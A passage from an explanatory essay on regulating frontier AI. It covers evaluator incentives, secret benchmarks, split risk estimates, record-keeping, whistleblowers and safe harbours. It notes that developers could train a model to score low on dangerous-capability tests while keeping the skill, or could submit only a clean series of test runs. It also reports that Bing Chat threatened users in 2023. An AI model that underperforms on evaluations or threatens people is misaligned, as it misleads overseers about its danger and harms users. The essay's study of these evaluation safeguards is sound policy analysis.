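This arrangement still requires a government that can discover misses. If officials discover a fraction m of them, the poor evaluator keeps 3 × (1 − m) on average, so good methods earn more only if m is above one third. By coincidence, a detection rate of one third is also enough to change the companies' behaviour in the race described earlier, if the evaluator can stop a company it catches. Bova and colleagues warn that where the real risk is low, the same system slows companies down for little benefit.

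The payment scheme suits a capability threshold better. If a model later completes an attack that an evaluator said was beyond it, officials can see that the evaluator was wrong, though they still have to judge whether the evaluator should have known. Under a probability target, if an evaluator approves an estimate of 1 in 10,000 and a disaster follows, the evaluator may have been wrong or only unlucky. If no disaster follows, officials learn almost nothing about whether the true figure was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

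Evaluators can also keep their tests secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks. When the evaluator hid the questions and their weighting, scores on most benchmarks moved closer to customer satisfaction, but scores on a few moved further away. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction. The simulated developers want high scores, whereas a developer facing a capability threshold wants its model to score low on dangerous tasks. Secret questions should still help, because the developer can't train the model to fail those exact questions while keeping the underlying skill.

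### Splitting up the estimate

Koessler and colleagues suggest another safeguard for probability-of-harm targets, giving each part of an estimate to a different person. For a biological attack, separate assessors might estimate how much a model helps with the initial idea, obtaining materials, growing the organism, preparing it for use and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step doesn't know which answer would bring the total under the limit, so working backwards from the desired result is harder.

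Splitting up the work helps only if the developer doesn't choose the assessors. In the earlier example, if five assessors each gave an estimate that was a fifth too low, they would bring 3 in 10,000 down to 0.98 in 10,000, even without coordinating. A regulator could pick assessors at random from an approved list, or pair each one with an assessor it chooses. Splitting up the work also makes it harder to account for links between the steps, so someone independent of the developer still has to combine the answers.

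The method is much less useful for a capability threshold, where the result depends more on observation. The nearest equivalent is to have graders mark answers without knowing whether a model helped produce them, as several uplift studies have done.

### Treating weak tests as bad news

A regulator can also assume the worst when the evidence is poor. For a capability threshold, this replaces Rule A with Rule B, so the developer no longer benefits from doing little testing.

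Under a probability-of-harm target, the regulator can judge a system by the upper end of the estimated range, so the system fails until better evidence brings that end below the limit. But the developer can also narrow the range by telling its specialists to sound more certain. The regulator would need to test those specialists' forecasts on questions with known answers, such as the number of cyberattacks reported in a year. If their "90 percent" ranges contain the true answer only 60 percent of the time, the regulator should widen the ranges before applying the limit.

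Both versions will block some harmless models, and the burden is heaviest for small companies. A $298,000 series of tests is a minor expense for a leading developer but could be prohibitive for a start-up. The regulator can reduce this problem by paying for standard tests, or by applying the presumption only to models with an independent sign of danger, such as high scores on an inexpensive first test.

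### Records, and the people who speak up

Every remedy so far depends on the developer keeping an honest record. Without one, a developer can defeat even Rule B. If a system fails 3 percent of the time, a developer that runs the full series of 149 tests 50 times has a 42 percent chance of getting at least one series with no failures. It can then submit that series and discard the rest. Medical researchers usually address this problem by registering a trial before it starts, and AI regulators could require the same for tests that count towards a threshold.

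*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that companies have a reason to avoid creating such records. It quotes legal advice warning that if engineers describe possible dangers in emails, an opposing lawyer may use the emails in court. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a case Ford lost and in which the company's internal communications about risk counted against it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them.

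Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to require documentation even where they don't yet know enough to restrict AI systems. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can justify delaying the first kind, but they argue that it makes the second more urgent because those rules produce the missing evidence. They also propose letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so that a company with unusually thin records would look careless. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined had such a rule.

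They defend compute thresholds for this limited purpose. A badly placed threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies if crossing it only obliges them to register a model, but the same mistake is far more serious if crossing it blocks a release.

Critics might object that the paperwork is a burden and that the information gathered could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that new rules would follow only if lawmakers found the evidence persuasive. They say less about companies that choose not to run tests. Those companies would have no results to record, so a duty to document findings works best alongside a minimum testing requirement.

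Records are particularly important for a probability-of-harm target. A developer should have to record each input to its risk model, who supplied it, the evidence for it and any later changes. If an assessor's first answer was 30 percent and the final report gives 10 percent, an auditor could then ask who changed it and why. Poggi and Strulovici's sliding penalty also depends on records, because after an accident the regulator must see what evidence the company had at launch and be sure that nobody improved it later.

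Employees need legal protection from dismissal and lawsuits if they report that a company has broken a rule, and Casper and colleagues also propose incentives for reporting. These reports can be very effective under a capability threshold. An employee could reveal, for example, that a model completed an attack in a test the company left out of its report. A dishonest probability estimate is harder to expose, because the company can say that its specialists changed their minds. If an employee says that a manager asked for a lower number, a record of the original estimate would make that account much stronger.

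If regulators want companies to disclose dangers before fixing them, they also need to protect those companies. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop suggested a legal "safe harbour" for good-faith disclosures. They cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share safety data directly with their regulator. A similar body for AI could collect reports of near misses that no threshold requires anyone to disclose, and modellers could use these reports to correct their estimates.

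A safe harbour should protect the act of reporting a danger without excusing the danger. If a company could escape liability for a known flaw by disclosing it and releasing the model anyway, disclosure would become a formality, like a Proposition 65 warning sign. The safe harbour could instead prevent a court from using the report as evidence against the company, provided the company fixes the flaw or holds the model back within a set period.
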